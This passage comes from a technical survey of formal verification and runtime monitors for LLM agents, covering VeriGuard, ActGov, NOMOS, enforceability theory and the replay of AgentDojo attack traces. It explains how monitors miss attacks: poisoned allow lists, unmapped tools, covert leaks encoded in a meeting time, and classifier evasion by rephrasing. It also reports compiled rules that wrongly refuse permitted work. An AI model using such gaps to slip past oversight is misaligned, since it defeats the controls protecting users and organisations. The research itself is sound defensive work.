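A shop could keep the plan language, the three checks and the translation into Dafny, but it would need its own contracts, sub-plans and formulas. He et al. wrote 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for a set of file and document tasks.

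### VeriGuard: contracts on policy code

VeriGuard, which Miculicich and colleagues presented in 2025, proves properties of the policy's own code. According to Yu and colleagues, it generates policy functions in Python and uses a static verifier called Nagini to prove that each function meets a formal contract. The contract is a Hoare triple, meaning that if the precondition holds when the code starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the system uses the counterexample to try again.

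A payment function's contract might require it to return "deny" whenever the payee is missing from a list it receives. A proof that the function meets this contract covers every possible payee and list, which no set of tests could do, but it doesn't cover how the list was filled. In VeriGuard, a language model matches the agent's data to the function's arguments at each check. If the model put an attacker's account on the list, the function would return "allow", and the proof would still be correct.

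In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism, that VeriGuard often verifies its policy logic separately from the states that agents actually encounter. Like Yu and colleagues, they promote a competing system, but the gap follows from VeriGuard's design as described. If a VeriGuard policy were moved to team chat, the proof about the function would still hold, but data would have to be matched to the function's arguments in a new way, and the proof never covered that matching.

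### ActGov: a search for counterexamples

ActGov narrows this gap by using one small vocabulary for both verification and enforcement. Before each decision, the monitor describes the situation in records with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether an action sends data out or where an argument came from. A language model drafts rules over these records from tool descriptions, harmless runs and failures under attack. A solver called Z3 then looks for a combination of records that the rules allow but a stated security assertion forbids:

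```
exists r, v:   Legal(r)  ∧  Policy(r, v)  ∧  ¬Assertion(r, v)
```

Here *r* is a set of record values and *v* is the decision to allow or deny. To illustrate the search, suppose an action is either outbound or not, its data comes from the user, a lookup or an untrusted source, and approval is either present or absent. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 situations. If the rule denies outbound actions with untrusted data unless someone has approved them, but the assertion forbids them even with approval, the solver would return the case "outbound, untrusted, approved". Somebody then has to decide whether the rule is too loose or the assertion too strict.

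If the solver reports that no such case exists, none exists among the situations the records can describe. The search covers only the assertions someone thought to write, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say the result guarantees that the policy has no conflicting rules or exploitable loopholes. The solver also examines one decision at a time and accounts for earlier events only through records, such as one that marks an approval as outstanding. The proof therefore does not cover errors in updating those records.

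The monitor computes some records directly from structured data. A language model produces the others by reading text and picking a value from the fixed set. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that this gives the model fewer ways to make a mistake than asking it to authorise the action, but a single wrong value could let an attack through.

The solver's query does not represent the bank or the chat application itself, so its answer remains valid in either if the records, rules and assertions stay the same. But the answer is of little use in a chat application where the monitor marks every web page as trusted.

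### NOMOS: checking rules without a solver

NOMOS works with rules so simple that checking them mostly means comparing sets of names. Each rule has five fields. The airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes:

```
id         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type       FORBIDDEN
tools      update_reservation_flights
predicate  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
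```

A FORBIDDEN rule blocks its tools while the predicate is true, whereas a PRECONDITION rule blocks them until the predicate becomes true. If a fact is missing, a FORBIDDEN rule therefore lets the call through, but a PRECONDITION rule stops it. For this reason, the compiler defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

A fixed vocabulary of 34 predicates covers the airline, retail and telecom domains. Its two hand-prepared tables are Enable, for the tools that can clear a predicate, and Reads, for the arguments it inspects. The compiler works in four passes:

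1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to express each clause as "block when" followed by a condition from the vocabulary. It does this five times.
3. RESOLVE tests every candidate rule against the tool list and the two tables, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

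The compiler determines from a rule's condition whether the rule is FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION. In an earlier version, the model chose the type, and some of its rules were inverted and blocked the permitted case.

The retail policy shows why the third pass matters. It tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The rule therefore also blocks find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip, which are the only means of authentication, so the agent could never authenticate a customer and every tool would stay blocked.

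RESOLVE finds the fault by comparing the rule's tools with the Enable table, and repairs it by subtraction:

```
guarded tools   all retail tools
Enable          find_user_id_by_email, find_user_id_by_name_zip
repaired rule   guarded tools minus the tools in Enable
```

The final rule guards ten tools, including get_order_details and cancel_pending_order. The agent can look up the customer, which clears the predicate and unlocks those tools.

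The same repair, subtracting the enabling tools, does not help the airline, which has no authentication tool. The predicate "user not authenticated" is true at the start, and no available call can make it false. The rule would block every tool it guards for the whole conversation, so RESOLVE rejects it. A rule that is sensible in retail is therefore impossible to satisfy in the airline domain with the same wording.

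A stronger language model doesn't remove the need for the check. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model for extraction, it produced an authentication rule that guarded every airline tool. NOMOS dropped the rule while loading the file.

| Structural defect | Example | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retail, of 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication needed for the customer lookup | 0 | 4 |
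| A confirmation rule guards read-only tools | Approval needed to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | An insurance condition on a tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the predicate | Authentication in the airline domain | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | A compensation condition on every tool | 11 | 2 |
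| Total | | 29 | 7 |

The defects affected 37% of airline candidates and 13% of retail candidates. The model processed each document five times, so many candidates are repeats, and the percentages measure how much of its output was faulty, not how many separate mistakes it made. No candidate was rejected for naming a tool that doesn't exist. After repairs, voting and merging, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

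Yu and colleagues froze a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and compiled it with various checks turned off. With all checks on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With no checks, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not. The test for whether a rule can function looks for mostly the same faults as the checks do, so the perfect score with all checks on is expected. The results without checks are more informative, because most of the rules, 11 of 19, could not function.

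A rule can also fail by never firing, which may happen when a payment rule is applied to a chat tool that lacks the argument the rule needs. For example, NOMOS's recipient_unknown predicate needs a `recipient` argument, which the Slack tool for inviting a new member does not have. A check on argument names catches this and substitutes a broader predicate that tests whether the user named the target of the action. The new rule can fire, but it no longer exempts recipients found in the transaction history, so it also blocks some legitimate work.

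These checks mostly examine rules one at a time. Two rules can each pass and still deadlock together when one guards a tool that the other depends on. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

### When a proof survives a move

The proofs of invariants share a structure that shows when they remain valid in a new domain. They use standard refinement reasoning from program verification, in which a proof about a simple model extends to a real system that stays within the model. Let *S* be a state of the model and *c* a state of the real application. Write *c ~ S* when *S* allows for everything relevant in *c*. For example, if a real file contains a secret, its label in *S* must be Secret. Let *e(t)* be the event or events that represent a real tool call *t*, and let δ be the formula that updates the model's state.

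```
Start:     c₀ ~ S₀, and S₀ meets the proof's starting conditions
Coverage:  every consequential call t maps to events e(t) that the monitor checks
Effect:    if c ~ S and t turns c into c′, then c′ ~ δ(S, e(t))
```

If these premises hold and the monitor enforces the same policy, the invariant holds in the new domain. The proof is again by induction. The real application starts within the model. When the monitor permits a call, coverage ensures that the model's trace includes the corresponding events, and the effect premise keeps the real state within the model's new state. The original theorem shows that this new state satisfies the invariant. The proof doesn't depend on the tools' names or the business they serve, but it does require the model to account for any change to the application that doesn't come from the agent's calls.

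Suppose a policy forbids confidential data from leaving the organisation, and its proof uses events for reading data, writing it internally and sending it outside. A company moves the policy to team chat and maps the ordinary posting tool to an internal write, but nobody maps the tool for scheduling messages. The agent reads a salary file and schedules a message containing the data to an outside client. Scheduling the message adds no event to the model's trace, so the policy never applies and the data leaves the next morning. The unmapped tool breaks the coverage premise, as the hard links did in Tether.

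Suppose someone maps the scheduling tool correctly, but the chat provider changes posting so that each post in a shared channel also goes to a partner company. The monitor still intercepts every post and treats it as an internal write. The real effect now exceeds what the model allows for that event, which breaks the effect premise. Soteria's check of each tool's output against its contract would catch some changes of this kind, but only after the tool has run, and a posting tool's output may look the same as before.

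In both cases the theorem still holds for the model, so rerunning the proof would succeed and reveal nothing. The developer has to check the mapping and the effects instead.

A company can protect the coverage premise by blocking any call it hasn't mapped, provided the call passes through the monitor. Sistla and colleagues do something similar with database access and background processes, whose details Tether doesn't model. The model can also safely overestimate an effect. For example, Tether counts a search through all files as having read the secret ones, even if none of their text reached the agent. This caution preserves the invariant but makes the agent less useful, and it accounts for 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

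Claims that a rule can work are more fragile in one respect, because removing a tool can easily make the rule impossible to satisfy. Removing a tool can't break an invariant that holds for every trace, since the remaining traces were already covered. If the retail authentication rule moves to the airline domain, the invariant that no guarded call runs before authentication still holds, but only because no guarded call ever runs. Similarly, Soteria's proof that a plan can finish requires tools to do at least what their contracts specify, whereas an invariant about leaks requires them to do no more than the model allows.

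### Whether the rules mean what the policy means

No refinement argument can establish that the policy itself is the right one. The basic economy rule shown above passes every structural check in NOMOS, yet it wrongly refuses some cabin changes. The airline lets basic economy customers change cabin as long as they keep their flights, but the same tool changes both flights and cabins, and the rule blocks all uses of it. Yu and colleagues confirmed four such false refusals in recorded runs. Their hand-written reference rule makes the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not expose it.

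A compiled rule can also check less than its policy clause requires. The policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for a travel agent allows a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some kind of change. Another extraction from the same policy produced a stricter rule that checks the title, so the fault can appear in one run and not in another. Some clauses never become rules. The compiler drew candidates from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy.

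Human review helps but does not guarantee that the encoded rules match the policy. He and colleagues reviewed their rules clause by clause, yet when they audited the results, they still had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones. The policy itself can also be ambiguous. Yu and colleagues compared their hand-written checker with a language model judge on 159 tool calls, using the same policy clauses, and the two disagreed on 77. The judge made factual errors in 30 of these cases. Another 43 were differences in interpretation, most often over whether one "yes" from the customer covers several announced changes or only the next one. The airline has to choose between such readings, because a theorem prover can work with either.

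Sistla and colleagues reasonably argue that invariants ease this problem, because a person can judge a short statement about secret data more easily than 24 interacting rules. But the person still has to know what the words refer to. "Secret data stays local" has a fairly clear meaning on a Linux machine, but not in a chat channel with outside guests.

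## What a runtime monitor cannot observe or enforce

Even an exact rule with the right meaning may be impossible to enforce. A monitor can only refuse calls, or at most change them, and it can base its decision only on what it has recorded. Computer scientists worked out the limits of refusal before language-model agents existed, and those limits hold in every domain. The information a monitor can record depends on the tools and people around the agent, so a requirement may be enforceable at a bank but not in a team chat.

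### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in one run. It doesn't know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor of this kind to enforce it:

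1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, which informally means that nothing bad ever happens. Its counterpart is a liveness property, which means roughly that something good can still happen. With *P* for the set of runs that obey the policy, *p* for a finite partial run and τ for a continuation, the definitions are:

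```
Safety:    if σ ∉ P, some finite beginning p of σ has  pτ ∉ P  for every τ
Liveness:  every finite p has some τ with  pτ ∈ P
```

Schneider's standard example of a safety property forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and refuses every send once a file has been read. Schneider's monitor stops the program, while agent monitors usually return an error and let the agent continue. Schneider also considered letting the program continue and found that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

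The requirement to read a file back after writing it is a liveness property. When an agent proposes to write a report, the record up to that point is the same whether or not the agent will later read the file. If the monitor allows the write, the agent may stop there and leave the requirement unmet. If the monitor blocks the write, it also prevents the runs in which the agent would have read the file. Similarly, in Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

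A designer can often substitute a safety property. For instance, after a write, the monitor could refuse every other call until the agent reads the file. If the monitor also controls the agent's final message, it could withhold "done" until the read. The agent could still run out of time before reading the file, and the substitute blocks harmless calls between the write and the read. Soteria checks the agent's plan in advance, which covers such later steps only if the agent follows the plan.

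A requirement that the agent's output reveal nothing about a secret fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and posts "Let's meet at three" if the salary is above $100,000 and "Let's meet at four" otherwise. An accomplice who knows the code learns whether the salary is above $100,000, but the trace contains only an ordinary message about a meeting. To detect the leak, the monitor would have to compare this message with what the agent would have posted if the salary had been different, and that run never took place.

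Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside messages once the agent has read a secret. FORGE's rules against leaks work this way, which is why they can block unrelated emails. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, but may forbid runs the original allows. In the extreme case, the stricter policy forbids every run.

### Monitors that change the run

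In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied edit automata, monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the run and insert an action that the program never proposed. In a later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, they judged monitors by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if every run that comes out of it obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy. By these standards, edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and every computable safety property except the one under which everything is a violation.

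In the file example, the monitor could meet the literal requirement by inserting a read after each write. If the requirement is meant to get the agent to compare the file with what it intended to write, the monitor can supply the file's contents but can't make the model compare them.

Alternatively, the monitor could hold back the write until the agent proposes the read, and then release both. But language-model agents usually wait for a tool's result before choosing the next step, so the monitor would have to make up a result for a write that hasn't happened. Tether avoids this for files by running commands in a disposable layer. No such layer exists for a payment that has reached another bank or a chat message that a colleague has read, so the extra powers of an edit automaton are less useful in some domains than in others. They also don't help with the coded salary message, because an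 edit automaton still observes only one run.

### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can identify the moment of violation, but it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this into a general test by separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe clock ticks, and most monitors can only observe the changes administrators make to people's roles.

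One rule forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure, while another requires a delivery within three time units of each request.

```
fail      tick  tick  login          the monitor refuses the login
request   tick  tick  tick  tick     the fourth tick breaks the rule
```

The monitor can enforce the login rule because only a login can break it, but it cannot enforce the delivery rule because a clock tick can break it and the monitor has to accept ticks. Under Basin and colleagues' theorem, such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when every violation becomes irreparable at an action the monitor can block, a program can decide whether a partial run can still be part of a compliant one, and the empty run complies. An algorithm can test whether a policy given as a finite-state automaton is enforceable, although the test can take a great deal of computation for large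 automata. No algorithm can do this for every policy given as an automaton with an unlimited stack, which can express rules such as "undo every step in reverse order after a failure".

This test is useful when a policy moves to a new domain, because the move may change who controls the decisive action. In a bank, only a transfer can break the rule that no money goes to an unknown account, and the monitor can block the transfer. In a chat application, the rule that no outsider may read confidential text can be broken if the agent posts such text in a channel that has a guest, or if a human administrator adds a guest later. The monitor can block the post but not the invitation. The designer therefore has to settle for either a weaker rule that covers only the people in the channel when the agent posts, or a stricter one that allows such posts only in channels that never admit guests.

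Time limits on the agent's own actions are easier to transfer between domains. In any domain, a monitor with a reliable clock can enforce "act only within 24 hours of approval" by refusing late actions, but it can't enforce "answer every customer within 24 hours".

### What the record of tool calls leaves out

These theorems assume that the monitor sees every relevant action. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep inside it, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. With agents, much of what matters never appears in the record of tool calls, and the available remedies differ. (Recorded benchmark runs often lack even simple facts such as approvals and timestamps.)

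A trace omits, among other things, the model's reasoning. It shows that the agent proposed a transfer, but not whether the user's request or a planted instruction led to the proposal. Logging the model's written reasoning gives investigators more evidence, but that text may not accurately describe what produced the call. No known method reliably reveals the reason for a call. A designer can make the reason matter less by checking where the call's arguments came from, as the payment rule does.

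More logging won't help a monitor judge the meaning of free text, because the words are usually in the log already. If the agent needs to say only a few things, a narrower tool can help, such as a fixed template that a bank's agent uses to confirm payments. In team chat, most of the agent's job is writing freely, so templates would make it much less useful, and the designer has to rely on a classifier or a human reviewer.

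A monitor cannot see all the effects of a general tool such as the shell. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that agents write scripts as they go, so nobody can model the scripts in advance. In their tests, even xargs, a standard command that builds and runs other commands, needed manual treatment. Better logging works for this problem, as with Tether, which handles shell commands and records operating-system calls. Replacing the shell with separate tools for the few operations the agent needs also works.

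Other people also change the environment. A colleague may add a guest to a channel, or a telecom customer may switch on airplane mode. If the application reports these changes, the monitor can look up the current state just before each call, but the state may still change between the lookup and the call. A narrower tool that checks the channel's membership and posts the message as one indivisible operation would close that gap, though it can't stop someone from joining later.

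A monitor that keeps a separate record for each session can miss patterns across sessions. With a limit of $500 per refund, an agent could issue ten refunds of $400 in ten conversations, and each would pass. A shared log would reveal the total if the monitor could establish that the refunds concerned the same person, which is harder when several agents or companies are involved. Surapani and colleagues say one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization is aggregation bounds, which limit what individually permitted actions can add up to. They also distinguish the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where content came from. A monitor that tracks both money and information across sessions would need both records.

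### How much of a written policy can be enforced

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how far exact checks could cover the policies in existing benchmarks. They call these checks symbolic guardrails, in contrast to neural guardrails, which rely on a language model or classifier. Of the 80 benchmarks they examined for the safety or security of tool-using agents, 49 gave the agent no policy. Another 19 stated only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests without defining "unsafe". Only five stated checkable rules that apply across tasks, and all five concerned agents that do a specific kind of work.

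From those five, Hong and colleagues selected τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records and has no policy of its own. They created one by having a language model write rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, then used an automated hazard analysis to find more rules.

They treated each sentence in the two existing policies as a candidate requirement and labelled it out of scope, enforceable, or likely not enforceable. A candidate was out of scope if it only provided information, concerned something other than the agent's behaviour, or (in the medical policy) was impossible given the tools. The rest were enforceable if any of six techniques could enforce them, and likely not enforceable otherwise. One author then wrote code for all the enforceable requirements except some medical ones,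 to confirm the label.

| Benchmark | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable | Share of those in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The most common technique was API validation, which checks a call's arguments against stored data before the tool runs. For example, it can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before the tool cancels it. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. The three other simple techniques were constraining the format of the model's output, using ordinary code to ask the user for confirmation, and replacing the model's wording with a template. Together, the four techniques covered 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The remaining five, all medical,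 needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

The 33 requirements that could not be enforced fell into four groups:

- Some governed the agent's manner, such as a medical assistant's duty to remain neutral.
- Some prohibited made-up information.
- Some prescribed a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Some depended on common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

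Hong and colleagues suggest that designers can make some of these rules enforceable by changing them. For example, a tool could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to check, but it would deny compensation to a customer who asks for "some money back".

The 74% figure comes from a favourable selection of policies. It excludes the 68 benchmarks that have no policy or only vague goals, and the researchers asked the language model that wrote the medical policy for verifiable rules. They call the figure a conservative lower bound because other techniques might enforce more. That is reasonable for these three policies, but not for company policies in general, which may be vaguer.

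In these benchmarks, most of the enforcement consisted of code that a new domain would have to replace. Most enforceable requirements needed only a simple check, but these checks often relied on details of the application. For example, checking that a ticket belongs to a customer depends on the airline's database and has no use in a chat application. Only five requirements needed general methods for tracking order and information flow, which might transfer more easily. Some requirements also need expert knowledge to enforce. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical requirements unimplemented because they had no medical expert to supply facts such as the proper dosage units for each drug.

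### Extra parameters, safety and utility

Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't receive. In τ²-bench, the tool for cancelling a ticket takes only the ticket's ID, which identifies the owner but not the person in the conversation. Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID as a parameter so that the guardrail could check it against the owner's. They extended six of the 16 tools in their τ²-bench setup and six of the eight in MedAgentBench, but none in CAR-bench.

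The agent supplies this ID, as it does the order date in AWS's refund rule. An agent that copied the owner's ID from the ticket would pass the check no matter who made the request. A host program could prevent this by taking the ID from an authenticated login.

Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the guardrails on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, 100 CAR-bench tasks and 300 medical tasks. They also created 50 adversarial medical tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule. In the runs without guardrails, the same checks recorded violations without blocking them. When a check needed an extra parameter, the researchers paused the run, returned to the point before the call, and asked the model to repeat the call using a version of the tool that included the parameter. They then resumed the original run, so the test didn't influence the agent. If the model couldn't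 supply the missing value, they counted the run as unsafe. If it didn't repeat the same call in five attempts, they recorded the result as unknown.

| Tasks and model | Unsafe runs without guardrails | Unknown | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 10% | 68% | 70% |
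| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.3% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench adversarial, GPT-5 | 62% | 4% | not measured | not measured |

No run with guardrails broke an enforced rule, but this follows from blocking every call that would break one, as does Soteria's full conformance. CAR-bench's own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The unsafe rates without guardrails may be lower for newer models, since switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the airline rate by more than half.

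Task success rose in every comparison in the table. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks were not (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5). After reading the traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal prevents the agent from finishing with a wrong action, and that the error message helps it find a permitted one. This agrees with the gains Palumbo and colleagues saw when FORGE blocked calls in customer service.

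Hong and colleagues also tested narrower tools on MedAgentBench. The original benchmark has the agent compose its own web requests with two general tools, GET and POST, which they replaced with eight specific tools. Before they added any guardrails, this cut unsafe runs from 39% to 23% on the ordinary tasks and from 78% to 62% on the adversarial ones. Unknown results on the ordinary tasks fell from 9.7% to 0.3%. Task success also fell, from 64% to 59%, but adding the guardrails raised it to 67%. This isn't significantly different from the 64% with the general tools, so the specific tools and guardrails together didn't measurably reduce task success.

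### When a predicate is an uncertain judgment

A formal policy can still include requirements about the meaning of text by using a classifier that gives a probability. The simplest approach is to set a threshold for each judgment, but this discards information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless. But an outgoing request that draws on both messages has about a 59% chance of containing secrets if the judgments are independent, and as much as 70% if they are not.

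Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk consistent with them. In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outside vendor. The monitor starts with three estimates:

```
0.9   file A contains sensitive data
0.2   file B contains sensitive data
0.1   the redaction tool fails
```

The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive. Assuming independence gives one answer, and allowing any correlation gives a higher one:

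```
Independent:   0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09;   0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272
Worst case:    min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1;   0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300
```

In the worst case, the redaction tool fails only on sensitive files, and its failures never coincide with sensitive data in file B. If the organisation blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it would block the email under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence. Correlated errors are quite plausible for software. A redaction tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so running it twice doesn't square the chance of failure.

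The exact calculation considers every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case. The approximation can cause unnecessary blocking, but it can't make a risky action look safer than the exact calculation would with the same estimates.

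On recorded agent runs small enough for both methods, the approximation caught every action that the exact calculation would block at risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. At least 98% of the actions it blocked would also be blocked by the exact calculation. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On the shell-command runs, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the actions that should have been blocked. The error rates were generated at random, so these results support the calculation but provide no evidence about how often real data would leak.

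Risk estimates also become more conservative over long runs. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that the result is sensitive is 100%. Information about how the errors are correlated can lower this bound, but someone has to supply it.

The error rates come from testing each tool on a labelled sample that represents its future work. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for the sample's limited size by using the upper end of a confidence interval. For example, a redaction tool that makes no errors in 100 tests gets a failure rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a change in the kind of text the tool receives.

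Suppose the 10% failure rate in the example came from formal contracts, and the company moves the system to team chat. There the tool misses nicknames and abbreviations and fails 40% of the time. The worst case is now min(0.9, 0.4) + 0.2, or 60%, but the monitor still calculates 30% because it uses the old rate. With a blocking threshold of 35%, it would send the file. The theorem remains true, since its bound holds only if the estimates are correct. To restore the guarantee, the company has to remeasure the tool on a labeled sample of chat messages and recalibrate the classifier that estimates whether a file is sensitive. Until then, the only safe assumption is that redaction may always fail, which raises the bound in this example to 100% and blocks the email.

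Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't influence the tools' errors, either because the tools receive only trusted input or because they resist manipulation. They leave others to test this assumption. It may be reasonable for a classifier that reads a bank's internal records, but in a chat that outsiders can join, an attacker can keep rephrasing a message until the classifier misses it.

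## Replaying recorded agent runs against general policies

Researchers can test a policy without running an agent by replaying recorded runs. They translate the runs into events that the policy's rules can refer to, then compute what a monitor would have decided at each tool call. Replay is inexpensive because the makers of several benchmarks have published their recordings, and it gives the same answer every time. In *AgentLTL* (2026), another framework for checking recorded calls, the verdict on a fixed trace doesn't depend on randomness in the agent or its tools.

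Replay can also directly test whether general rules work unchanged in several domains. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five such rules and applied them to recordings from all four AgentDojo domains and from two other collections, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains 483 attack chains in which each call looks harmless until the last one. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe.

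The translation keeps only what the rules need. For one STAC chain of four calls, it produces two typed events:

```
search_db                 no event
read                      no event
confirm_for_deletion      approval
delete                    destructive
```

A rule that requires approval before a destructive action did not flag this run, even though every STAC chain ends in a harmful step. The rule missed the attack because the translation inferred approval from the name of a tool that the agent called, which doesn't establish that any user agreed.

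### The payment rule in temporal logic

Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), a language for statements about events, the data in them and the time between them. In this language, the rule that an agent may pay only known payees is:

```
□ ∀p. ( transfer(p)  →  ◆ known_payee(p) )
```

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the trace, |
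| ∀p | for every payee *p*, |
| transfer(p) | if the agent transfers money to *p*, |
| → | then |
| ◆ | now or at some earlier point |
| known_payee(p) | the account data listed *p* as a sender or recipient. |

The logic is first-order because it can make statements about every payee, and temporal because it can refer to other points in the trace. A monitor looks for violations, so it works with the opposite condition:

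```
transfer(p)  ∧  ¬ ◆ known_payee(p)
```

The monitor raises an alarm for each *p* that makes this condition true. The first half keeps the search finite. Countless account numbers have never appeared in the account data, but the monitor has to consider only the one in the current transfer. (Kekatos and colleagues print this second condition with □ ∀p in front of it, which would literally demand violations, but their description matches the rule given here.)

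In both of the banking runs described at the start, the transaction lookup produces the event known_payee(supplier). The legitimate run continues with transfer(supplier) and the attacked run with transfer(attacker), and only the latter matches the violation condition. The rule refers only to the present and the past, so a live monitor could reach the same verdict before the money moved.

"Metric" means that a formula can limit how far back the monitor looks. The next condition raises an alarm when an agent exports an object *o* without consent from the past 24 hours:

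```
export(o)  ∧  ¬ ◆[0,24] consent(o)

hour  0   consent
hour 12   export      allowed
hour 48   export      violation
hour 50   consent
hour 60   export      allowed
```

Kekatos and colleagues ran this example through MonPoly, an existing monitor for the language, and got these verdicts. They had to write the log themselves because none of the attack recordings contains real timestamps. The example confirms that the language can express expiring consent, but it doesn't show how often agents act on expired consent.

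### Five general obligations

Each of the five rules requires approval before one class of risky action. Kekatos and colleagues chose the classes by meaning, rather than to suit any benchmark's tools. Their program assigns a tool to a class by searching for certain substrings in the tool's name.

They first replayed AgentDojo runs by an undefended GPT-4o agent. These included 1,931 successful attacks and 123 legitimate runs.

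| Action that needs approval | Examples of the strings | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | send_money, transfer, buy | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring something | set_, execute, update_ | 16.2% | 6.5% |
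| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

With so few benign runs, the true rate at which the rules fire on them could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Results were similar in recordings from 22 undefended models, where the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and fired on 17% to 35% of benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but would raise too many alarms to control an agent directly.

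The results differ widely between domains, which the averages do not show. The last column gives the share of successful attacks flagged, divided by the benign firing rate. A ratio of 1 would mean that an alarm does not help distinguish successful attacks from benign runs.

| AgentDojo domain | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
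| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.1 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.9 |

Comparing the first two columns shows that the banking result is weaker than it looks. Nearly every banking run moves money or changes a payment, whether or not an attacker is involved, so an alarm there is little evidence of an attack. Judged by the ratio between those columns, the rules did best in Slack, although Slack and travel together supplied only 53 legitimate runs.

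In travel, the rules rarely fired. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calls that send money or data. The strings they use to identify financial actions also include "book_" and "buy" but not "reserve", the verb in AgentDojo's tools for booking hotels, restaurants and cars. An agent could therefore reserve an expensive hotel for an attacker without triggering the rule about money.

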